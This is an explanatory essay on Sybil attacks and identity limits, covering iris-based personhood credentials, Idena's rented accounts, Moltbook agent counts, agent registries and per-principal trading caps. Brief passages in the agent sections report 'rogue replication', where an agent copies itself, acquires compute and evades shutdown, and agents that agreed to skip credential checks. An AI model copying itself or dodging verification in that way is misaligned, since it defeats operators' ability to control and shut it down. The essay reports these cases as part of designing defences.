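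If the chance of a false match between two people is *p*, a newcomer to a system with *N* members has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* chance of falsely matching at least one of them, which is about *Np* when small. A false-match rate of one in a million would be good enough for unlocking a phone, which makes one comparison. At that rate, a newcomer to a system with 18 million members would falsely match about 18 of them on average, so the system would turn almost everyone away. To wrongly reject no more than 1% of newcomers, the system would need a rate of about one in 1.8 billion, or one in 100 billion if it had a billion members.

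The total number of false matches grows even faster, because later applicants are compared against more people. Enrolling *N* people produces about *pN*²/2 false matches. If *p* is one in a trillion, that is about 160 for 18 million people and 500,000 for a billion.

An issuer can reduce false matches by requiring scans to be more alike to count as a match. But it will then fail more often to recognize someone who comes back for a second credential. If 1% of such attempts succeeded and each were independent, a person who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The issuer therefore has to limit attempts too, which is hard if it doesn't know who is making them. These calculations assume that the scans are genuine. As Adler and colleagues point out, false-match rates don't account for spoofing, such as presenting an artificial eye.

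### World

World, formerly Worldcoin, is the largest of the systems designed to show that someone is a unique person without identifying them. Its developer, Tools for Humanity, built a device called the Orb that scans people's irises and turns the scans into numerical codes. World then gives each person a credential that works with zero-knowledge proofs and nullifiers. Sam Altman cofounded both Tools for Humanity and OpenAI, and two OpenAI employees were lead authors on the personhood credentials paper. A Tools for Humanity employee also contributed ideas, but the paper says it doesn't endorse World or any other system.

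World had 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. By April 2026 it had verified almost 18 million people, according to InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026), which draws on Business Insider's reporting. That is less than 2% of its goal of a billion. Tools for Humanity, which had more than 500 employees, began laying people off in June. InternetUA suggests that many people don't want to hand over biometric data, and everyone who enrolls has to visit an Orb in person.

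Even so, services have started to accept the credential. Tinder users can get a badge for their profiles, and World has connected its system to Zoom and DocuSign. In October, it launched tools for banks to check that a customer is human (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*).

Regulators have objected mainly to how World collects data. Iris data is especially sensitive because people can't change their irises after a leak. Kenya suspended enrolment in August 2023 and Spain in March 2024, and Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World to stop operating there in May 2024. Some governments have since lifted their restrictions.

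People have also traded accounts. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) cites 2023 reports that sellers on Chinese social media and shopping sites were offering verified accounts from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. One article reported a price of $30 at one point. A more accurate scanner would not have prevented these sales, because each seller was a real person enrolling for the first time.

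### Tokens with a limited number of uses

A nullifier lets a forum recognize a returning user, but many services only need to limit how often each person uses them. *How to Win the Clonewars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) describes a method for this. Suppose each person may make 100 requests a day. Ann's credential contains a secret number, which her phone uses to calculate 100 serial numbers for that day. With each request, the phone sends one serial number and a zero-knowledge proof that it was calculated from a valid credential, today's date and a counter between 1 and 100. The service can't tell which credential or counter value she used, so her requests look unrelated.

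If a user's credential produces only 100 serial numbers, she would have to repeat one to make a 101st request, and the service would detect the repeat. Each request also includes a value that reveals nothing on its own, but the values from two requests with the same serial number reveal her identity, much as two points determine a line. Copying the credential to ten devices doesn't raise her limit, because they all produce the same 100 serial numbers.

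Privacy Pass, a set of internet standards that Cloudflare and Apple already use, is simpler. It relies on blind signatures, which let an issuer sign a token without seeing it, much as someone could sign a paper inside a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. A user's device can collect several signed tokens and spend one at each website. The website can check the signature and refuse a token it has already seen, but even the issuer can't tell whose it was. Issuers currently give tokens to users who have solved a puzzle or have a genuine device, and neither shows that the user is a unique person.

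*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes using the digital identity wallets that every European Union member state must offer by December 2026. The state issues a set of identity data that must be unique within that country. Ann's wallet would present this data to a separate token issuer, without her name or other details. The issuer would sign *k* tokens for her in each period, or epoch, and she would spend one each time she started a session at a participating website. Unused tokens would expire when the epoch ended. Only the token issuer would have to register with the wallet system.

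If a website accepts tokens from several issuers, Ann can start at most one session there for each token she has. With three issuers and 100 tokens from each, she could start 300 sessions. The website can't distinguish these from visits by 300 different people, so the tokens can limit how much each person uses a website but can't ensure that each person gets only one vote. The website also can't ban her for the rest of the epoch, because it doesn't know which later sessions are hers.

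Even this limit doesn't work yet, because the token issuer counts tokens per pseudonym and the current wallet design lets a user delete a pseudonym and create another. Someone who did this nine times could collect 1,000 tokens instead of 100. A person with several wallets could exceed the limit without deleting anything. The EU's wallet designers still require a limit on pseudonyms, but no wallet supports one.

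Porcelli's preferred design would not use tokens. The wallet would prove directly to each website that it holds valid identity data, and give the website a pseudonym that lasts for one epoch. This would limit each person to one identity and let the website ban that identity until the epoch ends. Nobody can deploy this version yet either, because the zero-knowledge specifications for the wallets leave out pseudonyms.

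PACT, which Mozilla announced in June 2026, would build anonymous credentials into browsers. It relies on things that are hard to get in bulk, such as an account, a subscription or a phone number. Porcelli objects that these cost an attacker no more than they cost an ordinary user. The related protocol also gives each credential one nullifier per epoch for all websites, so a user who visited two websites in the same epoch would be recognizable at both.

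### Renting identities on Idena

All these methods limit how many credentials a person can get, but holders can still let others use their credentials, as nominees in early companies lent their names. The best evidence of how far this can go comes from Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019 that promised each person one vote and an equal reward.

Idena's members all took a test at the same time, every one to three weeks. They had two minutes to solve six puzzles by picking the arrangement of pictures that told a story. Ohlhaver and colleagues report that bots failed to create false accounts between Idena's launch and May 2022, the period they studied. They estimate from anecdotes that an unusually quick person could pass with two accounts, or very rarely three.

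Many Idena accounts began sending their rewards to the same few addresses. In December 2020, an operator in Russia told the Idena team about more than 500 people who took the tests for pay or recruited others to take them. Some operators gave participants modified software that hid the private keys. The participants solved the puzzles while the operators controlled the accounts. Ohlhaver and colleagues call these operators puppeteers.

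The participants received local currency, but nobody knows how much. An account usually earned $2 to $14 per test, which took about half an hour. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate typical wages at $0.72 an hour in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, where two of the largest operators worked. At those rates, an operator would pay a participant $0.36 or $1.09 per test and keep the rest. A video from an operator in Egypt showed children taking part, and it is unclear whether anyone paid them.

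In March 2021, Idena let operators combine accounts openly in pools. Members could now join a pool without handing over their keys, and each pool got only one vote. But an operator with 100 accounts could also run one node instead of 100, which made large pools cheaper. Accounts outside pools fell from 62% of the network in June 2021 to 27% in May 2022. By then, the network looked like this, with the small pools' rewards and votes calculated as the remainder:

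| Type of account | Share of accounts | Share of rewards | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 27% | 18% | 89% |
| In small pools | 12% | 12% | 9% |
| In large pools (more than 15 accounts) | 61% | 70% | 2.4% |

Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. In every pool, they found signs that the operator had the members' keys, such as many accounts making transactions at the same moment. Some pools also sent money to one another, so the researchers concluded that only 23 entities ran them. These 23 controlled at least 40% of all accounts and about 48% of the rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of accounts and 24% of rewards. The true totals may be higher, because the researchers did not examine 84 medium-sized pools that held another 21.5% of accounts.

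The transactions are strong evidence that operators had the keys, but weaker evidence of what the participants understood. Some may have knowingly traded control for convenience. Ohlhaver and colleagues think this was uncommon in the largest pools, because they found no advertisements for such a service and no customer complaints. Operators with about 14% of all accounts also confirmed that they paid people to take the tests. Nikulin founded Idena and, like Berman, owns its tokens, so neither had much to gain from exaggerating the problem.

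The voting rule worked better than the reward rule. Operators cared more about money than votes, so they accepted a single vote in exchange for lower costs. An operator could have taken accounts out of a pool to get their votes back, but only after waiting three test periods. The independent members held most of the votes, and in May 2022 they changed the system so that rewards depended partly on how many tokens an account had locked up.

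### Recovery, expiry and repeated checks

Idena had already made it risky to buy an account outright. It locked 20% of each account's rewards as a stake, and anyone with the private key could withdraw the stake and close the account. A seller could keep a copy of the key and do this after the sale. But many of the puppeteers' participants had never seen their keys, so they could not make this threat, and the stake protected the puppeteers' control instead.

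Recovery works in a similar way. If the true holder can return to the issuer, cancel the old credential and get a new one, a thief soon loses access, and a buyer can't be sure of keeping what they paid for. Recovery does little about renting, because someone who expects another payment next month has no reason to cancel. Few of Idena's participants used the next test to start their own accounts, though this would probably have paid better. They would have had to learn how the system worked, run a node and exchange the tokens for local currency. Idena put warnings on its test pages for more than a year and a half, but the pools kept growing.

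Recovery also conflicts with privacy. If the issuer keeps no record of which credential is Ann's, it can't tell which one to cancel when she loses her phone. If it issues her another without cancelling the first, she may have two. A new credential with a new private key also produces new nullifiers, so someone banned from a forum could return by reporting a lost phone. Storing an encrypted link between the person and the credential would solve both problems, but whoever can decrypt the link could identify the holder.

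Expiry avoids some of this, because a lost or stolen credential soon stops working. It also turns a single purchase into a regular expense. If a credential cost $30 and never expired, an attacker could get 1,000 of them for $30,000. If each lasted a month and the price stayed the same, keeping 1,000 for a year would cost $360,000, though sellers would probably charge less for a credential that lasted only a month. Honest people would have to renew every month too, and a service would need a way to connect their new pseudonyms to their old accounts.

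Repeated checks confirm that the original holder is still involved, but not that the holder controls the account. Idena checked everyone at least once every three weeks, much more often than most people would accept for an iris scan or a visit to a government office, and the checks became regular paid work for participants. World has suggested checking each use with face recognition on the holder's own phone, but it acknowledges in its documentation that a phone under the holder's control can't be fully trusted. A paid holder could also pass the check whenever the renter asked.

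Porcelli mentions two further deterrents. One would reveal the identity of anyone who exceeded a limit, as Camenisch and colleagues' method does. The other would force sellers to risk their secret key whenever they helped a buyer, like building a credit card number into a password. Neither is part of Privacy Pass, and neither would deter someone who rents out a credential within its limits to a person they trust.

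None of these measures prevents renting, but personhood credentials make identities far more expensive. At $30 each, the 41 extra votes needed to reverse the close vote described earlier would cost $1,230, instead of about $6 with phone-verified accounts. An attacker who wants 10,000 identities also has to find 10,000 people, any of whom might reveal the scheme. These obstacles may protect a small poll or a free trial, but they would not deter the ticket brokers, who allegedly gained far more than $30 per account.

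### Exclusion, coercion and surveillance

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite. These people would lose access to important services that required a credential based on documents. Refugees and people who move or change citizenship would have particular difficulty. The EU wallets would leave out people who live elsewhere and anyone without a suitable device. Supporters reply that services can make credentials optional or accept several kinds, and that a well-designed system could help some of the 3.3 billion people who have no digital identity for online transactions. However, even optional credentials may become necessary in practice, because if most users have one, others may treat anyone without one as a probable bot.

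A person who has only one credential can also lose all access at once. An employer, a relative or an official can demand someone's phone, and a hostile government can refuse credentials to its critics. Letting people cancel and replace a credential in private would help against a relative, but not against a government that issues the credentials. Ford has suggested giving each person a moment alone at a pseudonym party, so that nobody can watch what they do with their credential. This protects a vote only if the person can use that moment to invalidate any copy someone else holds.

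Personhood credentials also make a service's mistakes more serious. Someone wrongly banned from a forum today can open another account, but if the forum requires a personhood credential, they may be unable to return. Services would need clear rules and a fair appeals process, which the cryptography does not provide.

Privacy advocates worry that people will speak less freely if they have to register, even when nobody can trace what they write. A dishonest website could also ask for a passport photo while pretending to renew a credential. But many services already ask for documents or phone numbers, which reveal much more than a personhood credential does. A credential improves privacy if it replaces those checks, but reduces it if services that used to ask for nothing start requiring one. Governments can influence which of these happens. India's Supreme Court, for example, ruled that banks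 may not require details from Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, to open an account.

### Several issuers

The issuer itself could launch a Sybil attack by adding false people to its list. The methods that protect honest users' privacy would also hide the false ones, because nobody can tell which key belongs to whom. Outsiders could compare the length of the list with the number of eligible people, but this would catch only a large fraud. Adler and colleagues recommend audits, open-source software and storing as little data as possible. They also want several issuers, so that no single one can exclude people or dictate terms.

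Each issuer gives a person only one credential, but a person can get credentials from several issuers. If a service accepts three issuers, one person can open three accounts, and an allowance of 100 free requests per account becomes 300. Adler and colleagues consider this an acceptable compromise, because three accounts are much less useful for large-scale deception than 100. Ohlhaver and colleagues add that letting people have a second identity may be desirable, because a single identity is a more tempting target for theft and coercion.

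For free requests, a person holding a few credentials instead of one does little harm, and the operator can lower the allowance per credential to compensate. Votes are more sensitive. In the vote of 520 to 480, 21 people on the losing side could reverse the result by using two extra credentials each, which would add 42 votes. If everyone used all three credentials, the outcome would be the same as with one, but people who care most or have the right documents are more likely to use the extra ones.

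A service can reduce the overlap by choosing issuers that serve different people, such as two states that each accept only their own residents. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could also check privately whether someone has already used that card with another issuer. But some people choose one issuer because they don't trust another, and wouldn't want the two to compare records. The check also doesn't work between an issuer that uses passports and one that scans irises, unless one of them starts collecting the same kind of data as the other.

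Adding issuers also gives an attacker more chances to find a weak one. If two issuers are careful and the third sells credentials to anyone who pays, an attacker can get an account for every credential the third will sell. The service can stop accepting that issuer once it finds out, but this would also lock out the honest people who enrolled there.

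## Limits on AI agents that can copy themselves

A personhood credential can limit a person to one account, but that person can still run thousands of AI agents. If a service gives each agent its own account, it again can't tell how many people control the accounts.

### What a copy costs

An AI agent consists of a model, whose weights are the numbers it learned in training, and the software and files around it. Much of that software and those files can be plain text. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, for example, people write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, according to *When Agents Talk* (2026).

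An operator copies an agent by duplicating its files, starting another instance of the same model and giving it a new key or account. An operator who has the model's weights can run the copy on any suitable computer, while one who rents the model from a company opens another session. Either way, the new identity is nearly free, but the operator pays for computation whenever the copy does something.

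The cost of computation does little to discourage an operator from splitting one agent into many. Suppose an agent uses $10 of computation to process 100 orders. A hundred copies that process one order each would also use about $10, plus a little for each copy to read its instructions. If the operator only wants a vote or a sign-up bonus from each copy, the copy can stop after a few seconds. The operator may not need copies at all, because one running agent can use 100 keys in turn.

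An agent might also copy itself, either because its operator lets it delegate work or without permission. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, calls the dangerous version "rogue replication". Here, the agent copies itself, obtains computing power and evades shutdown, so the copies keep running after the original task ends. The framework recommends limiting the number of copies, their resources and their total spending, and suggests using models that aren't capable enough to replicate in this way.

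A service that discovers 100 copies started by an operator can ban or sue the operator. But an operator may not know that rogue copies exist or be able to stop them. Those copies still need computing power, so whoever supplies it may be able to shut them down.

### Agents and owners on Moltbook

At the end of January 2026, the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change Moltbook's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database listed 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner. Moltbook didn't limit registrations, so a simple program could have added millions more. It also couldn't check whether an "agent" was an AI model or a person with a script.

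The average doesn't show how many agents a typical owner ran. An agent could register with a single request, and a person was supposed to verify it afterward by email and a post on X. Some of the 1.5 million may therefore be registrations that nobody claimed.

By contrast, *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) found that only eight of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agents had more than one agent. The paper used data collected between 27 January and 9 March, and concluded that Moltbook had no bot farms.

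That conclusion is too strong, because one person can have many X accounts. About 76,000 of the linked accounts (71%) had a default picture and no description. Some may belong to people who joined X only to verify an agent, but one operator could have obtained all 76,000 for about $7,600 at the Cambridge index's average price of 10 cents per X verification. Neither study explains the difference between the two counts.

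*Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for signs that the same operator controlled several agents, such as identical posts, activity at the same times and names that differed only by a number. Of 27,270 agents, 3,734 (13.7%) showed at least one sign, but only 20 showed three or more. A single sign is weak evidence because unrelated agents with the same model and similar instructions might write the same post. A careful operator could also avoid some of these signs by varying the names and posting times.

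An operator who faces no effective rate limit doesn't need many identities. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments on Moltbook. Their share fell to 0.5% after the site intervened.

On 8 February, Moltbook introduced limits for agents in their first 24 hours, including three posts and 20 comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared the weeks before and after. The totals in the last two rows multiply their averages by the number of new agents:

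| | Week before | Week after |
|---|---|---|
| New agents | 24,478 | 68,629 |
| First-day actions per new agent | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| First-day posts per new agent | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Total first-day actions | About 806,000 | About 272,000 |
| Total first-day posts | About 93,000 | About 245,000 |

Actions per new agent fell by 88%, but the total fell by only 66% because many more agents joined. Total posts rose even though each new agent posted slightly less. Moltbook was attracting a lot of attention at the time, so this doesn't show that operators created agents to evade the limits. Comments also collapsed across the whole site that week, so the new limits probably didn't cause the entire fall in activity. The average of 3.6 posts exceeds the limit of three, which suggests that Moltbook didn't enforce it consistently.

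### Agent registries

Agent registries are meant to help agents find and assess one another. Under ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registries on Ethereum and similar blockchains, each agent gets a numbered token as its identity, and others can leave feedback about it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 173,473 registrations on three blockchains by 13 May 2026. By October, blockchain-based AI markets had more than 550,000 registered agents, according to *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026).

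Most identities Xiong and colleagues examined were placeholders. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed a service. On Ethereum, 446 batch transactions created 15,607 agents, 48% of the total, and the top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of agents.

Some of this concentration comes from platforms that register agents for their customers, and such a platform can look like an operator with thousands of copies. One account on Base, associated with the platform Nookplot, received 6,975 agent identities but passed 6,909 of them to different addresses.

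Ownership of agents on BNB Smart Chain appeared broad, with the top 1% of wallets owning only 12% of them, but two templates supplied 85% of the agents' usable descriptions. Thousands of customers may have chosen the same product, or a few operators may have created thousands of wallets. The number of agents per wallet isn't enough to tell which happened.

The feedback system is even easier to manipulate. ERC-8004 prohibits owners from rating their own agents, but they can do so from a new wallet. One top rating was enough to lift the median agent's score above 90 out of 100, at a median cost of 0.3 to 5.5 cents, depending on the blockchain. On Base, the median agent had received 70 cents in payments, about 259 times the cost of the rating.

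Xiong and colleagues traced the wallets that first funded each reviewer's wallet. This test flagged 74% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59% on BNB Smart Chain and 91% on Base as possible members of coordinated groups. Strangers can also share a funding source, as in token giveaways, so a shared source suggests coordination but does not prove it. In the largest groups, however, reviewers also reused the same scores and labels across many agents, which makes coordination more likely.

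Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting each principal's influence instead of each address's. They suggest grouping reviewers by source of funds or verified identity and capping each group's effect on a score.

### One cap under different defenses

Suppose a marketplace lets each AI agent trade up to $1,000 a day, and an operator wants to trade $100,000. The operator needs 100 agents. Assume that trading earns a profit of 1%, so each agent makes $10 a day at the limit. The phone price below is the estimate of 15 cents per account from the earlier example:

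| Defense | Operator's cost for 100 agents | Operator's daily trading |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per agent only | Almost nothing | $100,000 |
| Phone number for each agent | About $15 once | $100,000 |
| Refundable deposit of $5,000 each | About $68 a day in lost interest at 5% a year | $100,000 |
| Fee of $100 each | $10,000 once | $100,000 |
| Cap per principal | No gain without nominees | $1,000 |
| Charge of 0.1% on all trades | $100 a day, the same as with one agent | $100,000 |

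The deposits total $500,000, which would stop an operator who can't raise that much. An operator who can raise it loses 68 cents a day in interest on each agent and earns $10. The marketplace would have to require a deposit of $73,000 per agent to make the lost interest equal the profit. Someone who wanted to trade $100 a day and earn $1 could not justify a deposit that large.

An agent trading at the limit recovers the $100 fee in ten days. The fee would deter an operator who needs the agents for only one day, since 100 agents would cost $10,000 and earn $1,000. But the person who trades $100 a day would need 100 days to recover the fee. A daily fee high enough to deter copies would also deter the first agent, as with the caps discussed earlier.

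A cap per principal is the only defense in the table that limits the operator. To get around it, the operator needs 99 other people to act as principals. If each sold a credential for $30, the price one article reported for verified World accounts, the operator would pay $2,970, which the extra agents would earn back in three days.

The percentage charge, like any proportional rule, gives the operator no reason to make copies but doesn't limit how much one party can trade. It would suit a marketplace that only needs to recover the cost of the computing resources the trades use.

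Another possible defense is to test each agent's ability. *Fortytwo* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of AI models that answer questions and rank one another's answers. A new node must first complete test questions in its claimed areas of expertise, and the computation this requires is meant to discourage anyone from joining many times. But if one copy of a model can pass, the others probably can too, so the test shows that a node can do the work but not that a different entity runs it. If each test used $2 of computation, testing 100 copies would cost $200.

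### Limiting what customers can lose

How much customers could lose may matter more to a marketplace than how much an operator trades. Zhang and colleagues' system, AgentValve, limits those losses without counting identities. It works like the maximum-flow score discussed earlier, except that the capacity of each link is the amount of money one agent will risk on another.

Before a payment goes through, the system finds one or more chains of links from the buyer to the seller with enough capacity, and reserves that capacity so that no other payment can use it. The system releases the capacity if the buyer later gives positive or neutral feedback, and permanently removes it if the feedback is negative.

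Suppose all the links from honest agents to the operator's agents have a combined capacity of $1,000. The operator can create 100 copies and claim that they trust one another with millions, but honest buyers can still have at most $1,000 at risk with all of them together. This limit applies to the amount at risk at any one time, so if buyers approve their purchases quickly, the same $1,000 can support $100,000 of trade in a day.

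An attacker could also pose as a buyer and give honest sellers bad feedback to use up other agents' capacity. Zhang and colleagues limit the length of each chain to restrict this damage. If a chain can have at most four links, an attacker who pays honest sellers $100 can destroy at most $300 of capacity between honest agents.

Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a network derived from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. Losses stayed within the limit with up to 10,000 simulated Sybil identities. This is good evidence that extra identities alone don't raise the limit, but the test can't show how much trust real agents would extend to an attacker. Approving a typical payment cost between 4 and 21 cents, which is a lot when the median agent on one blockchain had received 70 cents in total.

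### Tying agents to a principal

To apply a cap per principal, a service has to know which agents act for the same principal. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, explains why existing proofs of personhood don't solve this. They rely on a person's body or position in a social network. An AI agent has no body that makes it unique, and anyone who can run it can duplicate its abilities at almost no cost.

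They suggest three possible substitutes: a fingerprint of the model, a statement from the operator, or a deposit. A fingerprint is a poor way to count participants because it would be the same for all 100 copies and for unrelated customers' agents that use the same model. A statement from the operator works only if someone can check it, and a deposit limits copies only to the extent shown in the table.

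Reid and colleagues instead propose giving each person at most one root credential and binding every agent to the person it acts for. Other agents and services could then see when several agents belong to the same person. If 50 agents belonging to one person all praised a seller, a reputation system could count them as one.

The personhood credentials described earlier could do this without revealing the principal's name. Adler and colleagues suggested that people could use them to show that an AI agent acts for a real person. For example, Ann's phone could sign a statement linking an agent's key to her pseudonym at the marketplace. If she authorized 100 agents, they would all present the same pseudonym, and the marketplace could add up their trades.

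The marketplace would have to update the total before approving each trade. If 100 agents each requested a $1,000 trade at the same moment, and the marketplace checked each request against an old total of zero, it would approve them all. Reid and colleagues give a related example in which a company authorizes a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 partway through several days of negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one.

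Ann could also trade on several marketplaces. Personhood credentials give her unrelated pseudonyms at different services, so 100 marketplaces with a $1,000 cap could each let her trade $1,000. A single cap across all of them would require a shared way to count her trades, which tokens with a limited number of uses could provide. But under Camenisch and colleagues' method, using the same serial number twice reveals the user's identity, so Ann's agents would have to coordinate to make sure no two of them used the same one.

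Delegation may also make nominees easier to use. On Idena, participants had to take a test every few weeks. With delegated credentials, a nominee might only have to authorize the operator's agent once, and the agent would do everything else. This would appear legitimate to the marketplace because a real person would have authorized the agent, as the system requires.

### "Know your agent" checks

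Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, recommends a set of checks for public services and businesses that deal with customers' agents. When an agent makes a request, the service should:

1. Check the digital signature of the company or person that runs the agent.
2. Check that the customer has authorized this particular action and has not withdrawn permission.
3. Apply its own limits, and ask the customer to confirm anything unusual or irreversible.

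The service then sends the customer a receipt, so they can see what the agent did and challenge it. These checks mainly protect customers from agents that exceed their authority. The checks alone don't prevent copying, because 100 agents could each carry valid permission to trade $1,000. To enforce a cap per principal, the service would still have to add up the trades made for each customer.

An agent might not identify itself. Loosemore points out that some agents work through a customer's own browser or phone, so they appear to the service as an ordinary signed-in customer. The service should therefore limit important actions whether or not it can detect an agent. If the marketplace applied the $1,000 cap to Ann's account, the cap would hold whether Ann, one agent or 100 agents used the account. Stopping her from opening a second account would be harder.

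Payment companies have gone further than most other services. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026. Some bank customers can authorize an agent to buy things with their cards, and the shop and the banks can see that an agent made the purchase. A spending limit on the card would cover all the agents that use it, because the bank already adds up the card's payments. But the limit would apply per card, and one person may have several cards.

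Reid and colleagues find that, outside payments, technical standards for agent credentials are fairly mature, but no widely trusted organization issues the credentials. Companies that run agent platforms can issue credentials to their own agents, but people who run agents on their own computers have no comparable issuer. Canceling a credential is also difficult without a central service that everyone checks. Credentials that expire quickly would help, but they don't suit agents that run for months.

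Reid and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites, as the closest model for an issuer. It might be a good model for proving that a message came from a particular agent, but an issuer that worked the same way would not limit how many agents each principal has. Let's Encrypt checks who controls a web address, and one person can control many addresses.

A verification system also works only if the agents use it. Xia and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents that were supposed to verify each other's credentials occasionally agreed to skip the check. A marketplace's own software should therefore refuse unverified requests, so that the decision isn't left to an agent.

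### When the principal is a company

Reid and colleagues' proposal gives one root credential to each human principal, but many agents work for companies. The marketplace could count a company in several ways:

| What the marketplace counts | Daily limit for a company with 1,000 employees and 20 subsidiaries | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Each employee | $1,000,000 | Hire or invent employees |
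| Each registered company | $21,000, including the parent | Register more companies |
| The whole group | $1,000 | Hide who owns a company |

Basing allowances on the number of employees gives large companies a great advantage, even if the employees never use the marketplace. Giving each registered company the same allowance is simpler, but anyone who can register companies cheaply can repeat the original attack with companies instead of agents. Giving a whole group of companies one allowance prevents this, but may leave a large business with the same allowance as a person working alone.

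The marketplace could set a higher limit for companies that can show why they need it, but it would have to investigate them and find out who owns them. Hidden ownership defeated the voting cap in *Pender v. Lushington*, where the share register listed the nominees but not the people they represented. A public list of company owners would help only if the owners told the truth or someone checked.

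An agent's operator and its principal may also be different parties. The consumer agent that Cequence observed had one operator but many customers. If the marketplace applied its $1,000 limit to the operator, all those customers would have to share it. To give each customer a separate limit, the marketplace would have to check their credentials itself or trust the operator's claims about who they were, which would give an unlimited allowance to any operator who could invent customers.

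### When an agent has no principal

Some agents may have no principal who can answer for them. An owner might die or abandon an agent that still has money to spend, or an agent might copy itself without permission. Reid and colleagues note that others could still attribute the actions of unauthorized copies to the organization that first deployed the agent. An investigator could start with that organization, but it may no longer control the copies.

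A service could refuse agents without a verified principal. This would keep out rogue copies that can't obtain a credential, but also people who value their anonymity or have no access to an issuer. The service could instead put all such agents under one shared cap. If the marketplace let them trade $1,000 a day in total, making copies would not raise the limit, but one operator could use the whole allowance and leave nothing for anyone else. Charging for each trade would avoid this, but would again favor whoever had the most money.

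The law has not settled who should pay when an autonomous agent causes harm. Xia and colleagues cite an argument for holding people and companies responsible under existing law rather than making AI systems legal persons. They consider it unresolved how this would work when a user's agent delegates a task to another agent, which may delegate it again. A cap per principal raises the same question, because somebody must decide whose allowance the last agent in the chain is using.

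### Votes for copied digital minds

In all these examples, the agents are tools of an operator. If the operator used 100 of them to vote, this would be an ordinary Sybil attack, and the answer would be to count the operator once. But if some future AI systems have interests of their own and deserve political rights, each copy might be a separate individual with its own claim to a vote rather than a false identity.

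*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, discusses digital minds that can copy themselves. Such a mind could multiply as fast as it could obtain computers, whereas human populations grow slowly. Each copy would also begin with the same opinions as the original, while children often disagree with their parents. If every copy had an equal vote, any group of digital minds could gain political power by making more copies.

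Suppose one of the 480 voters on the losing side of the earlier 520 to 480 vote is a digital mind. It could reverse the result by making 41 copies of itself before the election. The copies would pass an identity check because each would be a real voter. The other side would have the same incentive to make copies, so the result could depend on who could afford the most computers.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), Bostrom and Shulman argue that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society must either change the one-person, one-vote rule or regulate the creation of such minds. The situation they describe doesn't exist yet.

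One change to the voting rule would be to divide the original mind's vote among its copies. A mind that made 99 copies would become 100 voters with a hundredth of a vote each, so, as under any proportional rule, splitting wouldn't increase its total voting power. But the copies would have different experiences and might come to disagree. After 20 years, one of them could be as distinct from the others as a human is from a sibling, yet it would still have only a hundredth of a vote because it began as a copy.

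Making new copies wait before they can vote would preserve equal votes but only delay the problem. Suppose copies could vote 18 years after they were made, and the descendants of one mind doubled in number every year. After 38 years, more than a million of them would be old enough to vote. The East India Company's waiting period had a similar weakness.

A society could also use a voting rule that extra voters can't exploit, but if extra votes are free, few people would accept such a rule for running a country. Conitzer's result means that even the most responsive one would settle almost every choice between two options by tossing a coin.

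Regulating the creation of minds could keep every vote equal. The government might license a limited number of new digital voters each year and refuse to register any others. Minds could still be created in secret but would have no vote, which could leave many individuals without political rights through no fault of their own. The government would need a fair way to allocate the licenses, because it could otherwise choose its own voters by approving only minds that supported it.
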